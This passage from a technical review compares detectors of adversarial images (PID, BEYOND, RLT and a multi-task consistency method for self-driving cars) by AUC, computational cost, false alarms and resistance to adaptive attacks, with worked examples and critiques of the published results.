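The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. With the adversarially trained VGG19, the full L1 distance had an AUC of 66.08% against PGD limited to 1/255 and 91.16% against PGD limited to 8/255. A weak attack typically leaves the network with low confidence in its wrong label, as in the example, while a strong attack raises that confidence and increases the distance.

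### Results across ten attack settings

Han and colleagues protected a VGG19 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The second model was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer that splits images into patches of 16×16 pixels. They attacked every CIFAR-10 test image that the protected network classified correctly, and 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, one from each class.

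The ten settings cover seven attacks. Four appeared in earlier sections: PGD and AutoAttack, each run at limits of 1/255 and 8/255, Carlini-Wagner at two strengths, and DeepFool. The other three are black-box attacks. Square uses only the network's output scores, and Triangle Attack uses only its predicted labels. VNI-FGSM attacks a substitute network, relying on the altered images to fool the protected one too.

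The table compares PID with three other detectors by average AUC. EPS-AD uses a diffusion model to compute a statistic for each image, then measures how far that statistic is from its usual values on normal images. SID and EPS-AD both learn from adversarial examples, so Han and colleagues trained each of them twice, once on examples that targeted the protected network and once on examples that targeted a similar one.

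| Detector | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, normal training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 99.29% | 99.30% | 98.31% | 96.81% |
| Diffusion filter | 94.59% | 71.26% | 92.83% | 67.43% |
| SID, similar network | 82.12% | 73.84% | not tested | not tested |
| SID, protected network | 87.58% | 77.56% | not tested | not tested |
| EPS-AD, similar network | not tested | not tested | 85.80% | 91.53% |
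| EPS-AD, protected network | not tested | not tested | 87.49% | 93.56% |

PID's main advantage is consistency. Its lowest AUC in the 40 tests was 92.23%, while SID fell to 40.09% in one test and EPS-AD to 55.48% in another. The other detectors sometimes beat PID on strong attacks. On the normally trained ResNet50, EPS-AD reached 99.89% against PGD at 8/255, compared with 98.54% for PID. But against DeepFool, Square and Triangle Attack, EPS-AD's AUC was 55% to 62%. SID, trained on the same attack against the same network, also beat PID against PGD at 8/255 on the normally trained VGG19, by 99.35% to 98.54%.

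For three of the four protected networks, PID's AUC was lowest against VNI-FGSM. That makes sense because VNI-FGSM is designed to produce images that also fool networks it didn't attack, so they are more likely to fool PID's second model. The lowest AUC, 92.23%, was for the adversarially trained ResNet50, which VNI-FGSM fooled on only about 9% of images. If the AUC covers only successful attacks, it is based on roughly 90 adversarial examples and could easily be off by a few percentage points.

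Han and colleagues report AUCs but no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so it isn't clear how many attacks PID would miss at a threshold that keeps false alarms low enough for everyday use.

### Choosing the second model

Han and colleagues compared three kinds of second model. The convolutional network in the last row was a ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and the more modern ConvNeXt-S for ImageNet.

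| Second model | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, normal training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 99.29% | 99.30% | 98.31% | 96.81% |
| CLIP | 98.36% | 98.37% | 95.34% | 94.28% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional network | 95.14% | 92.75% | 96.93% | 95.06% |

The transformer had the highest average in every column. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how often an attack on one network also fools another. They tried three attacks on each pair of networks and kept the highest rate. On ImageNet, examples made for a ResNet-50 fooled a ResNet-152 on 86.7% of images but ViT-L/16 on only 18.8%. On CIFAR-10, examples made for a ResNet-56 fooled ViT-L/16 on 5.3%. PID could miss fewer attacks than these figures suggest, because two fooled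 networks may give different wrong answers.

Accuracy on normal images probably explains much of the difference between the other two kinds. The adversarially trained ResNet34 classified only 83.44% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it often gave the protected network's correct label a low probability. On ImageNet, Han and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt-S's lead over CLIP to its higher accuracy on normal images.

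CLIP is still a reasonable choice for an operator with no training data, because it can classify images without further training on the task. The transformer needed 20 rounds of additional training on CIFAR-10, although Han and colleagues used a ready-made version for ImageNet.

### Is PID lightweight?

Han and colleagues call PID "lightweight", which is a fair description of its setup. On ImageNet, an operator can download the second model, choose a threshold from normal images and start detecting. PID also avoids the many steps of a diffusion model.

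It doesn't describe the running cost well. PyTorch's documentation pages for *resnet50* and *vit_l_16* list each ImageNet model's size and the billions of operations (GFLOPS) in one forward pass.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25,557,032 | 304,326,632 | 11.9 |
| Billions of operations per image | 4.09 | 61.55 | 15.0 |
| File size | 97.8 MB | 1,161.0 MB | 11.9 |

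Running both models takes about 16 times as many operations as running the ResNet-50 alone, compared with about four times for feature squeezing with three filters and twice for AmI. PID adds only one forward pass, but through a far larger network. Han and colleagues don't report running times, which also depend on the hardware.

The difference is probably much larger on CIFAR-10. The standard ViT-L/16 takes images of 224×224 pixels, so an operator would normally enlarge CIFAR-10's 32×32 images first. VGG19 can process them at their original size, which has 49 times fewer pixels. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists 19.63 billion operations for VGG19 at 224×224, which implies about 0.4 billion at 32×32. The transformer would then need roughly 150 times as many operations as the network it checks.

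A smaller second model could avoid most of this extra computation, and for many operators that would be worth slightly weaker detection. ConvNeXt-S needs 8.68 billion operations, so running it alongside a ResNet-50 takes about three times as many operations as running the ResNet-50 alone. In the ImageNet tests, choosing the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S over the transformer lowered the average AUC by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

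A small transformer such as ViT-B/32 might need even less computation, though Han and colleagues didn't test it. It has larger patches and fewer layers than ViT-L/16 and needs 4.41 billion operations, about as many as a ResNet-50. Mahmood and colleagues found that examples made for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 fooled ViT-B/32 on 6.6% of images, only slightly more than the 5.3% for ViT-L/16. But PyTorch lists its ImageNet accuracy as 75.9%, compared with 79.7% for ViT-L/16, so it would probably cause more disagreements on normal images.

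### An attacker who knows both models

All the results so far come from attacks that ignore the second model. Han and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of both models, who looks for a perturbation r that makes them choose the same wrong label t. The attack minimises

L(f(x + r), t) + λ·L(g(x + r), t),

where L measures how far a model is from predicting t. They set λ to 1, which gives the two models equal weight, and used PGD with a limit of 8/255.

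| Dataset and training of the protected network | AUC, ordinary PGD | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 98.54% | 58.13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.68% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet, normal | 98.54% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 96.17% | 86.00% |

With the normally trained VGG19, PID did only slightly better than guessing. The transformer does little to stop an attack that targets it. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked ViT-L/16 directly with PGD, its accuracy fell to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. The transformer performs well in PID because attacks on convolutional networks rarely transfer to it, and that advantage disappears when the attacker also optimises against the transformer.

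Adversarial training of the protected network helped considerably, but a more determined attacker could probably lower these AUCs by trying other values of λ, taking more steps, or choosing the easiest wrong label for each image. The 87.19% and 86.00% are results against one fairly simple adaptive attack.

Han and colleagues reply that such an attacker is idealised, since PID itself has access only to the protected network's outputs, and that attackers with full knowledge have broken many other detectors too. Real attackers do often know less. But the ViT-L/16 in their ImageNet tests is a public model, so an attacker who guessed that PID used it could download an exact copy. Training a private version offers limited protection. When Mahmood and colleagues trained two separate copies of ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made for one fooled the other on 89.6% of images. An attacker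 could also train a substitute for the protected network and attack the two substitutes together.

Mahmood and colleagues also provide some evidence that supports Han and colleagues. Their defence picks randomly between ViT-L/16 and a large convolutional network for each image. An attacker who knew all the CIFAR-10 training data and could query the defence, but couldn't see its parameters, trained a single substitute model to attack. The defence still classified 57% of the attacked images correctly, about 26 percentage points more than a single model. With full access to both models, a joint attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet. That attack didn't require the two models to make the same mistake, so PID would have caught some of its examples.

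PID looks useful against attackers who don't expect a second model, but much less useful against those who do, unless the protected network is itself hard to fool.

### Ordinary mistakes on normal images

Two models can also disagree because one of them has made an ordinary mistake. On CIFAR-10's normal test images, the normally trained VGG19 was 92.21% accurate and the transformer was 98.35% accurate. So the transformer was right and VGG19 was wrong on at least 6.14% of these images (98.35 − 92.21), or 614 of the 10,000. With the adversarially trained VGG19, which was 74.19% accurate, the minimum rises to 24.16%.

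PID gives each of these images a score of at least 0.5, because the transformer assigns its highest probability to another label and so can't give VGG19's label more than 0.5. But these images don't appear to count towards the AUC, because Han and colleagues selected only images that the protected network classified correctly. The reported AUCs therefore measure how well PID separates successful attacks from correct answers, rather than from all normal images.

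*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) also compared adversarial examples only with correctly classified normal images, and set its threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of those images. Monteiro and colleagues kept misclassified normal images in their data and labelled them normal. This probably explains some of the gap between their AUC of 91% to 93% and PID's 99%, although their second network was also more similar to the first.

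By a rough calculation, including the excluded images could lower PID's AUC from 99.29% to about 96.3%. This assumes that PID cannot tell these images, which are 6.14% of the normal images, from adversarial examples (an AUC of 50%), and that its AUC for all other normal images is 99.29%. The overall AUC is then 0.9386 × 99.29% + 0.0614 × 50%. The same calculation for the adversarially trained VGG19 gives about 87.4%, much lower than the published 99.30%.

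Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that PID flags 5% of the normal images that VGG19 classifies correctly. Those alarms make up 4.6% of all normal images. If the threshold is below 0.5, PID also flags the 6.14% of normal images that only the transformer classifies correctly, for a total of about 11%. With the adversarially trained VGG19, the total is about 28%. If the operator instead limits alarms to 5% of all normal images, the threshold has to be high enough to leave some of these disagreements unflagged, and PID will then miss some attacks too.

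Whether these extra alarms are a problem depends on what the operator wants to reject. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) argues that a system should reject inputs it is about to misclassify, whether or not anyone has altered them. It points out that adversarially trained networks classify more than half of adversarial CIFAR-10 inputs correctly. By that standard, PID is right to flag the 614 images, because VGG19 misclassifies them. But an operator who suspends an account after several alarms would punish users for the network's mistakes.

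Tramèr counts any rejection of an unaltered input as an error, so rejecting a normal image that the network already misclassified doesn't change the total number of errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that defences which refuse some inputs report how this affects accuracy on normal data. For PID, that would mean reporting the share of all normal images it flags and how many of the flagged images the protected network classified correctly.

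A second model that differs more from the first may produce more of these disagreements. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the less alike two models' training methods are, the more often exactly one of the models classifies an image correctly.

A detector can avoid the problem by not using the protected network's answer. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) presents a detector that uses only CLIP to measure how closely an image matches a small set of captions. It relies on the observation that adversarial perturbations shift CLIP's internal representation of an image in a consistent direction. The protected network's ordinary mistakes can't affect the resulting score, but the score doesn't show whether an altered image has actually fooled that network.

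### Why not use only the better model?

Keeping both models forces an attacker to fool them with the same image and into the same answer. On CIFAR-10, the transformer is more accurate than VGG19, and PID already runs it on every image, so an operator might reasonably want to use it alone. That would remove the disagreements and most of the ordinary mistakes, and stop attacks designed for VGG19. But attackers would then target the transformer, which the PGD results show they could easily fool.

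The operator can't simply use the transformer's answer whenever the two labels differ. The system would then return the transformer's answer for every image, and an attacker would only need to fool the transformer. Having two models helps only if the system rejects the image, or sends it to a person, when the models disagree.

If the system rejected every image on which the two models' labels differ, it would accept the same images and return the same answers whichever model was the protected one. But PID's score depends on the second model's confidence as well as its label, so swapping the models would change some decisions, though probably not most of them.

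There are also practical reasons to keep the first network. It may belong to another company or be the version that a regulator has approved. It may run on a phone or camera that can't run the transformer, with a server checking its answers afterwards. An adversarially trained network is also worth keeping because it made the adaptive attack much less effective. Switching to the larger transformer can also lower accuracy. PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet parameters for ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.13% and 80.86%, while its default ViT-L/16 scores 79.66%.

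## BEYOND and RLT: replacing a large outside model with the network's own layers

BEYOND, the detector introduced in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), makes altered copies of an image, as feature squeezing did, and passes them to an outside model, as PID did. Yun and colleagues designed RLT (Recovery and Logit Testing) in 2025 to avoid the outside model, and revised it in 2026. RLT looks for signs of an attack in the protected network's own layers.

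### Fifty copies and two checks

BEYOND's outside model is self-supervised, meaning it learned from images without labels. Its training rewarded similar representations (internal vectors) for altered copies of the same photograph. He and colleagues mainly used SimSiam and added a small classification layer so that it could also predict labels.

BEYOND makes 50 copies of each input by flipping, cropping, changing colours and converting to grey. The random seed is fixed, so the same image always produces the same copies. The detector then makes two checks:

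- The label check counts how many copies the self-supervised model gives the same label that the protected network gave the original.
- The representation check measures the cosine similarity between the original's representation and each copy's. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the protected network labels a normal photograph "dog", and the outside model labels 46 of the 50 copies "dog". After an attack, the protected network labels it "airplane", but the outside model gives that label to only three copies. BEYOND flags the image because three is too few. It also flags an image if too few copies have representations close to the original's. The printed algorithm mistakenly reverses this second test by counting the dissimilar copies and rejecting an image when there are few of them.

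Only the label check compares predictions. The representation check doesn't use the protected network, so it can flag an altered image that didn't fool the network.

He et al. explain the representation check with a simple approximation. Suppose an attack shifts an image's representation by a vector s, but by only s′ once the image is altered. The representations of the attacked image and its altered copy are then at least ‖s‖ − ‖s′‖ apart. If the shifts have lengths 5 and 2, the distance is at least 3. A normal image has no such shift, and the model has learned to keep the representations of its altered copies close to the original's. The argument assumes that altering the image weakens the perturbation. If s′ is as long as s, it doesn't guarantee any distance between the two representations.

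Some alterations satisfy this assumption better than others. He et al. derived a condition under which an alteration weakens an attack and tested it on 1,000 PGD examples. Rotation met the condition for 99.9% of them and colour changes for 99.0%, but horizontal flips for only 25.9%. Detection was also better with colour changes, resizing and rotation, which gave an average AUC of 97.09%, compared with 92.59% for grey conversion, flips and crops.

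### What BEYOND detects

With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, BEYOND's AUC was between 98.89% and 99.28% for all five attacks. With a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, the AUC was between 95.46% and 97.59% for three attacks. BEYOND used no adversarial examples to set its thresholds.

The detection rates at fixed false positive rates are less impressive. They come from tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

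| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% false positives | CIFAR-10, 3% | ImageNet, 5% | ImageNet, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.16% | 76.37% | 61.05% | 51.74% |
| PGD | 82.80% | 69.50% | 89.80% | 82.20% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.48% | 85.29% | 76.69% | 68.50% |
| AutoAttack | 93.42% | 88.33% | 84.25% | 72.06% |

Part of the problem on ImageNet is probably that the outside model is less accurate than the network it checks. It classified 68.30% of normal images correctly, compared with 80.86% for the ResNet-50, so on at least 12.56% of normal images the ResNet-50 was right and the outside model was wrong. To keep false alarms at 5%, the label check has to accept most of these images, and a threshold that lenient will also accept some attacks. On CIFAR-10, the two models were almost equally accurate.

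BEYOND also improved an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Against AutoAttack, the system correctly classified or flagged 84.40% of images, up from 66.20% for the network alone. He and colleagues also report a rise in accuracy on normal images, from 92.23% to 92.83%, which is possible only because they count rejecting a misclassified normal image as a success.

### Two goals that conflict

An attacker who knows about BEYOND has to fool the protected network, make the outside model give most copies the same wrong label, and keep the copies' representations close to the original's. He et al. argue that the last two goals conflict, because changing the copies' labels takes a large perturbation and keeping their representations close takes a small one.

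The adaptive attack was designed to fool the classifier and both of BEYOND's checks at once. When the two checks were weighted equally, BEYOND's AUC fell to 63.91% on CIFAR-10 and 88.49% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Attacking only the label check left the CIFAR-10 AUC at 82.03%, so targeting both checks makes the attack much stronger. Perturbations above 16/255 defeated the detector completely.

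Orthogonal-PGD, the adaptive attack that Bryniarski and colleagues used against SID, is a harder test. It adjusts its steps so that progress towards fooling the classifier doesn't undo progress towards evading the detector. At a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, BEYOND's robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the system either classifies correctly or flags) was 13.80%. Allowing a 50% false positive rate raised it to only 48.20%, slightly worse than flagging half of all images at random.

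With an adversarially trained protected network, robust accuracy was 94.50% at a 5% false positive rate, though some of that comes from the network itself. The conflict between BEYOND's two checks makes attacks harder to optimise but doesn't prevent them, as the results with the ordinary network show.

### The cost of the outside model

In the ResNet-110 comparison, BEYOND adds 20.62 million parameters to protect a network of 1.73 million, a ratio of 11.91. PID's transformer is also about 12 times the size of a ResNet-50. BEYOND's ratio is high mainly because a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 is very small. Yun and colleagues list 38.2 million parameters for a larger SimSiam model, only about 1.5 times the size of a ResNet-50.

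He and colleagues give BEYOND's computation as 0.715 billion operations, but this can't cover all 51 images (the original and its copies). That would be 14 million operations per image, fewer than the model's 20.62 million parameters, and a full pass uses every parameter at least once. The figure must be for roughly one pass, so the full check would take about 36 billion operations.

He and colleagues measured an inference time of 1.12 seconds for BEYOND, compared with 9.22 seconds for LNG, a detector that compares each input with a stored set of examples. Using fewer altered copies of the input reduces BEYOND's running time. Detection of ordinary attacks generally improved with more copies but levelled off at about 50, while smaller sets were better at detecting adaptive attacks. He and colleagues suggest that a large set contains many similar copies, which give the attacker more information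 about each kind of alteration.

### The "few large shifts" premise

RLT is based on the idea that an attack produces an unusually large change at a few points in a network. A small perturbation may barely affect the early layers, then grow suddenly between two later÷layers. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, built a separate detector on the related idea that attacks affect a network's layers unevenly.

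To test the premise, Yun and colleagues compared normal images with altered versions of them. For each layer k, they measured the average squared change in its values, d_k. They then calculated how much the change grew by the next layer:

A_k = d_(k+1) / (d_k + a small constant).

If the change is 0.02 in one layer, 0.03 in the next and 0.30 in the one after, it grows by a factor of 1.5 and then 10. The upper limit for each transition between layers was the mean growth under harmless crops, flips and random noise, plus three standard deviations.

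At least one transition exceeded its limit in 87.5% of the attacked pairs, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly transformed pairs. These figures are averages over four attacks and 12 combinations of dataset and model, with two ResNets and two VGG networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The rates for individual attacks ranged from 76.4% for Carlini-Wagner to 99.9% for PGD.

This is good evidence that attacks cause unusual growth, but the rate for harmless changes is low partly because the same kinds of change were used to set the limits. The evidence that the growth is confined to a few layers is weaker. The largest transition accounted for 70% of the total growth on average, but only 51% with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. This transition was usually just before the output on CIFAR-10, but at the first stage for the VGG networks on ImageNet.

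The measurement also requires the unaltered image, which a detector never has. RLT therefore uses two indirect tests. Recovery Testing examines the network's internal values, and only Logit-layer Testing compares predictions.

### Recovery Testing

Recovery Testing checks whether a network's middle layers are consistent with the last layer before the output. Yun and colleagues used only normal images to train small networks, called recovery modules, to reconstruct the values in each middle layer from those in that last layer. If an attack has caused a sudden jump between layers, their usual relationship should no longer hold and the reconstruction should be poor.

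For each middle layer k, the error e_k is the squared distance between the real values and the reconstruction. With n layers to reconstruct, the score is

RT(x) = [log n − H(softmax(e))] · log(mean of e).

The softmax turns the errors into shares that sum to one, and H is the entropy of these shares, which is highest when they are equal. The first factor therefore measures how concentrated the errors are, and the second measures how large they are.

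Suppose there are four layers with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The softmax assigns about 95% to the last layer, so the first factor is 1.39 − 0.26 = 1.13. The mean error is 2, whose logarithm is 0.69, so the score is about 0.78. Four errors of 2 have the same mean but score 0 because they are equal.

The size of the errors mattered much more than their concentration. Removing the size factor lowered the average AUC on CIFAR-10 by 10.02 percentage points, while removing the concentration factor lowered it by 1.04. Recovery Testing works well on most attacks, but little of its success comes from the errors being concentrated in a few layers.

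### Logit-layer Testing

Recovery Testing can't check the output layer because there is no later layer to reconstruct it from. Logit-layer Testing instead transforms the image and runs the protected network again. It uses one to six transformations. Unlike the fixed filters in feature squeezing, these are trained. Yun and colleagues trained them on normal images to change the internal features a lot but the prediction very little. The same transformations should change the prediction more when the image is adversarial.

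For transformation g, let Δℓ_g be the squared distance between two vectors. One is the prediction for the transformed image. The other has a 1 for the label that the network gave the original image and 0 for every other class. Let Δz_g be the average squared change in the internal layers. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

LT(x) = average over g of [log(H(p) · Δℓ_g) − log Δz_g],

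where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction for the original image.

Suppose the network returns (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for an image, so the comparison vector is (1, 0, 0). If the transformed image gives (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), Δℓ is 0.035. If it gives (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), Δℓ is 0.915. With an entropy of 0.375 and an internal change of 2 in both cases, the scores are about −5.03 and −1.76. Whenever a transformation changes the predicted label, Δℓ is at least 0.5.

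The comparison of predictions, Δℓ, is on average the least important part of this score. Removing it lowered the average AUC from 98.05% to 93.89%, while removing the internal change lowered it to 81.34% and removing the entropy lowered it to 80.19%. Δℓ mattered most for detecting the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the AUC fell from 97.08% to 82.97% without it.

Removing entropy cut the AUC for PGD from 98.61% to 59.37%, even though PGD usually makes a network very confident, which means low entropy and a lower LT score. In the experiment on the premise, no PGD example had an LT score above the normal range. RLT probably flags unusually low scores as well as high ones, which would explain why entropy helps it detect PGD.

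### Combining the scores

RT and LT have different scales, so Yun and colleagues convert each score to its position among scores for normal images, then to the matching point on a standard normal curve. A score at the median becomes 0, and one higher than 99.4% of normal scores becomes 2.5. The combined score is

RLT(x) = RT_norm² + LT_norm².

Squaring makes −2.5 count as much as 2.5, so an image at the median on one test and at either extreme on the other scores 6.25. If the two tests were independent, about 5% of normal images would score above 6, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag this image.

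Calibration requires separate sets of normal images. In the revised CIFAR-10 experiment, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to train the recovery modules and transformations, another 5,000 to set the normal ranges, and 5,000 more to choose the threshold. On a final 5,000 images, the false positive rate was 5.58%, close to the intended 5%. The threshold can be chosen with fewer images, but with 100, the false positive rate had a standard deviation of about two percentage points across samples.

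### Detection with and without the outside model

The table compares AUCs for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The BEYOND figures match those that He and colleagues published.

| Dataset and attack | BEYOND | RT alone | LT alone | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 98.89% | 99.93% | 97.50% | 99.85% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.28% | 96.89% | 98.61% | 99.37% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 99.20% | 99.90% | 97.08% | 99.91% |
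| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.16% | 99.99% | 99.60% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 99.27% | 85.38% | 97.47% | 95.95% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 97.59% | 94.31% | 96.18% | 97.60% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 96.26% | 99.99% | 97.89% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 95.46% | 92.18% | 94.06% | 91.19% |

RLT uses no outside model, and it matches or beats BEYOND in six of the eight tests. It does worse on Square and on Carlini-Wagner for ImageNet. In both cases LT alone beats the combination, so adding the second test doesn't always help.

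Yun and colleagues also adapted RLT to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 80 recovery modules. The AUC was 95.14% for FGSM and 90.68% for PGD on CIFAR-10, and 88.18% and 84.54% on CIFAR-100. RLT therefore seems to suit convolutional networks better.

At a false positive rate of 5% and a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RLT detected 99.27% of PGD examples, 90.46% of Carlini-Wagner, 88.86% of AutoAttack and 84.84% of FGSM. BEYOND detected more AutoAttack examples and slightly more FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples, though it was protecting a different network. In another FGSM test, lowering RLT's false positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced detection from 86.79% to 57.67%. If ten of 10,000 images were FGSM examples, the stricter setting would detect about six and raise about 100 false alarms.

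The AutoAttack results are inconsistent. RLT detected only 93.87% of AutoAttack examples even at a false positive rate of 50%, which limits its AUC to about 97%. Yet the main comparison reports an AUC of 99.99% for the same attack, limit and network. The two experiments must have differed in some way, and the lower result is safer for an operator to rely on.

### An attacker who knows about RLT

The table gives robust accuracy under Orthogonal-PGD with a normally trained ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

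| Perturbation limit | False positive rate | BEYOND | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (about 2.5/255) | 5% | 88.38% | 75.40% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 98.81% | 99.58% |
| 8/255 | 5% | 13.80% | 33.70% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 48.20% | 80.77% |

RLT resists the larger perturbations better, but the attack still succeeds on two thirds of images at a realistic false positive rate. Using both tests helps, since removing either one reduced robust accuracy to about 17% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate.

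Yun and colleagues also tried an attack that minimises

−L(x + r) + λ · RLT(x + r),

where r is the perturbation and L is the classifier's error. The conversion to normal positions is a staircase function with no useful slope, so they gave the attack a straight-line approximation to follow. With three values of λ, robust accuracy was between 20.72% and 23.39%. This simpler attack was stronger than Orthogonal-PGD, so 33.70% isn't the worst case.

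They examined why the attack is difficult. In 99.8% of successful PGD examples, changes that would increase the classifier's error tended to raise the RT score. Unlike BEYOND's two checks, RT and LT did not consistently conflict with each other.

Robust accuracy under the weighted attack was above 93% with an adversarially trained network. In a separate test, one adversarially trained network classified 55.88% of attacked images correctly by itself, and adding RLT raised the system's robust accuracy to 83.08%. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test attacks designed to break the premise by disturbing many layers and the output together.

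### When normal images change

Yun and colleagues set RLT's threshold for 5% false positives on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then applied it to altered but harmless ones.

| Change to normal images | False positive rate, original threshold | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

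If a camera started producing heavily pixelated images, the detector would be almost useless until someone recalibrated it. Recalibration fixes the false alarms, but the detector then usually misses more attacks. In a related experiment that used the growth A_k in place of RT, a threshold based only on cropped images detected 96.12% of attacks but flagged 26.61% of harmlessly flipped images. Including crops, flips and noise in the calibration brought false alarms to about 5% on all three, but detection fell to 88.41%.

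### What RLT saves and what it still needs

On the ResNet-110, RLT adds 2.59 million parameters, or 1.49 times as many as the protected network has, while BEYOND adds 11.91 times as many. In a PGD test on CIFAR-100, shrinking RLT's recovery modules from 2.98 to 0.24 times the network's parameters lowered the AUC only from 99.84% to 99.57%. The modules can be shrunk less when the protected network is smaller. For a MobileNet, cutting them from 1.89 to 0.07 times the network's parameters lowered the AUC from 97.37% to 87.66%.

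Yun and colleagues report 0.491 billion operations for RLT and 0.715 billion for BEYOND. The difference is larger if BEYOND's figure covers only one of its 51 passes. RLT needs one extra pass through the protected network for each transformation, and it detected attacks about as well with one transformation as with four. With one transformation, RLT runs two passes plus the recovery modules.

They report no running times or memory use during operation, so it isn't clear how much of this saving an operator would see. Memory could be a problem, because RLT has to keep the middle layers' values until the last layer is ready, while an ordinary classifier can discard most of them along the way. In the ResNet-110, RLT can take values from 56 blocks.

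RLT also takes more preparation than PID. The operator needs access to the protected network's internal layers and must train the recovery modules and transformations, set aside separate normal images for calibration, and choose the layer where each test begins. Using the same starting layer for both tests lowered the average AUC by 0.83 to 1.33 percentage points compared with the best separate choices, but finding those choices requires adversarial examples. If the protected network changes substantially, the operator may have to retrain the modules and recalibrate the detector.

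## Multi-task consistency: comparing models a vehicle already runs

A self-driving car already runs several vision models on each camera frame. Qualcomm (2020), which makes chips for cars, listed more than 30 neural networks running at the same time in its driving software. Its researchers Cong Chen, Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit check two such models against each other. They presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and released the paper, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, in August 2026.

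Their detector compares object detection, which draws a labelled box around each object, with instance segmentation, which marks each object's exact pixels. Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, which give one label per image, both models return a list of objects with their positions. On a normal frame, the two lists should largely match.

### Matching objects and scoring a frame

Two reported objects match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose each model draws a box 100 pixels square around a car. If one box is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 67%. If it is 40 pixels to the right, the IoU is 6,000/14,000, or 43%. With a minimum IoU of 50%, only the first pair matches.

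The segmentation model also gives each object a box, and the published algorithm compares only boxes and labels. It would miss an attack that distorts an object's mask without moving its box.

If M objects match, the share of matches is C_det = M/N_det for detection and C_seg = M/N_seg for segmentation, where N is the number of objects each model reports. The consistency score C is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which simplifies to

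C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg).

Suppose a frame shows a car and a pedestrian. Both models find the car, but only the detection model finds the pedestrian. Then C_det is 1/2, C_seg is 1 and C is 2/3, or about 0.67. The detector flags frames that score below a threshold, so it would flag this frame at a threshold of 0.75 but accept it at 0.5. Chen and colleagues give 0.75 as an example of a threshold that causes false alarms and 0.2 as one that misses attacks. They leave the choice to the operator.

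One missing object lowers the score much less on a busy street. Suppose both models report the same 19 objects, and the segmentation model also reports a pedestrian that an attacker has hidden from the detection model. The score is 38/39, or 0.97. One of the tested pairs averaged 0.91 on normal frames, so the detector would almost certainly accept this frame. Chen and colleagues say their method works wherever the perturbation is, but a whole-frame score is much better at catching widespread disruption than a single hidden pedestrian.

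### Similar models make the best pairs

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models, made from six detection models and five segmentation models. They used 1,000 images from the dataset introduced in *BDD100K* (2018), a large collection of driving scenes in varied weather. Eight of the models had a ResNet as their backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, and the other three had transformers. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 16/255, twice the largest limit in the PGD tests of PID. The attacker had full access to one model in the pair and ignored the other.

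Every pair had an AUC above 85%, and most were above 95%. The best reached 99.9%. These were pairs of closely related models, such as Faster R-CNN for detection and Mask R-CNN for segmentation, both with ResNet backbones.

This is surprising, because PID worked best with a second model very different from the first. The attack on Faster R-CNN did carry over to Mask R-CNN. Mean average precision (mAP) measures from 0 to 100 how well a model's objects match the labelled ones. It fell from 30.2 to 0.18 for Faster R-CNN and from 19.8 to 1.5 for Mask R-CNN. But the two models failed in different ways, with Faster R-CNN reporting many more objects than Mask R-CNN, especially riders and motorcycles. Two fooled object detectors agree only if they report the same false objects in the same places, which is less likely than two fooled classifiers picking the same wrong label out of ten.

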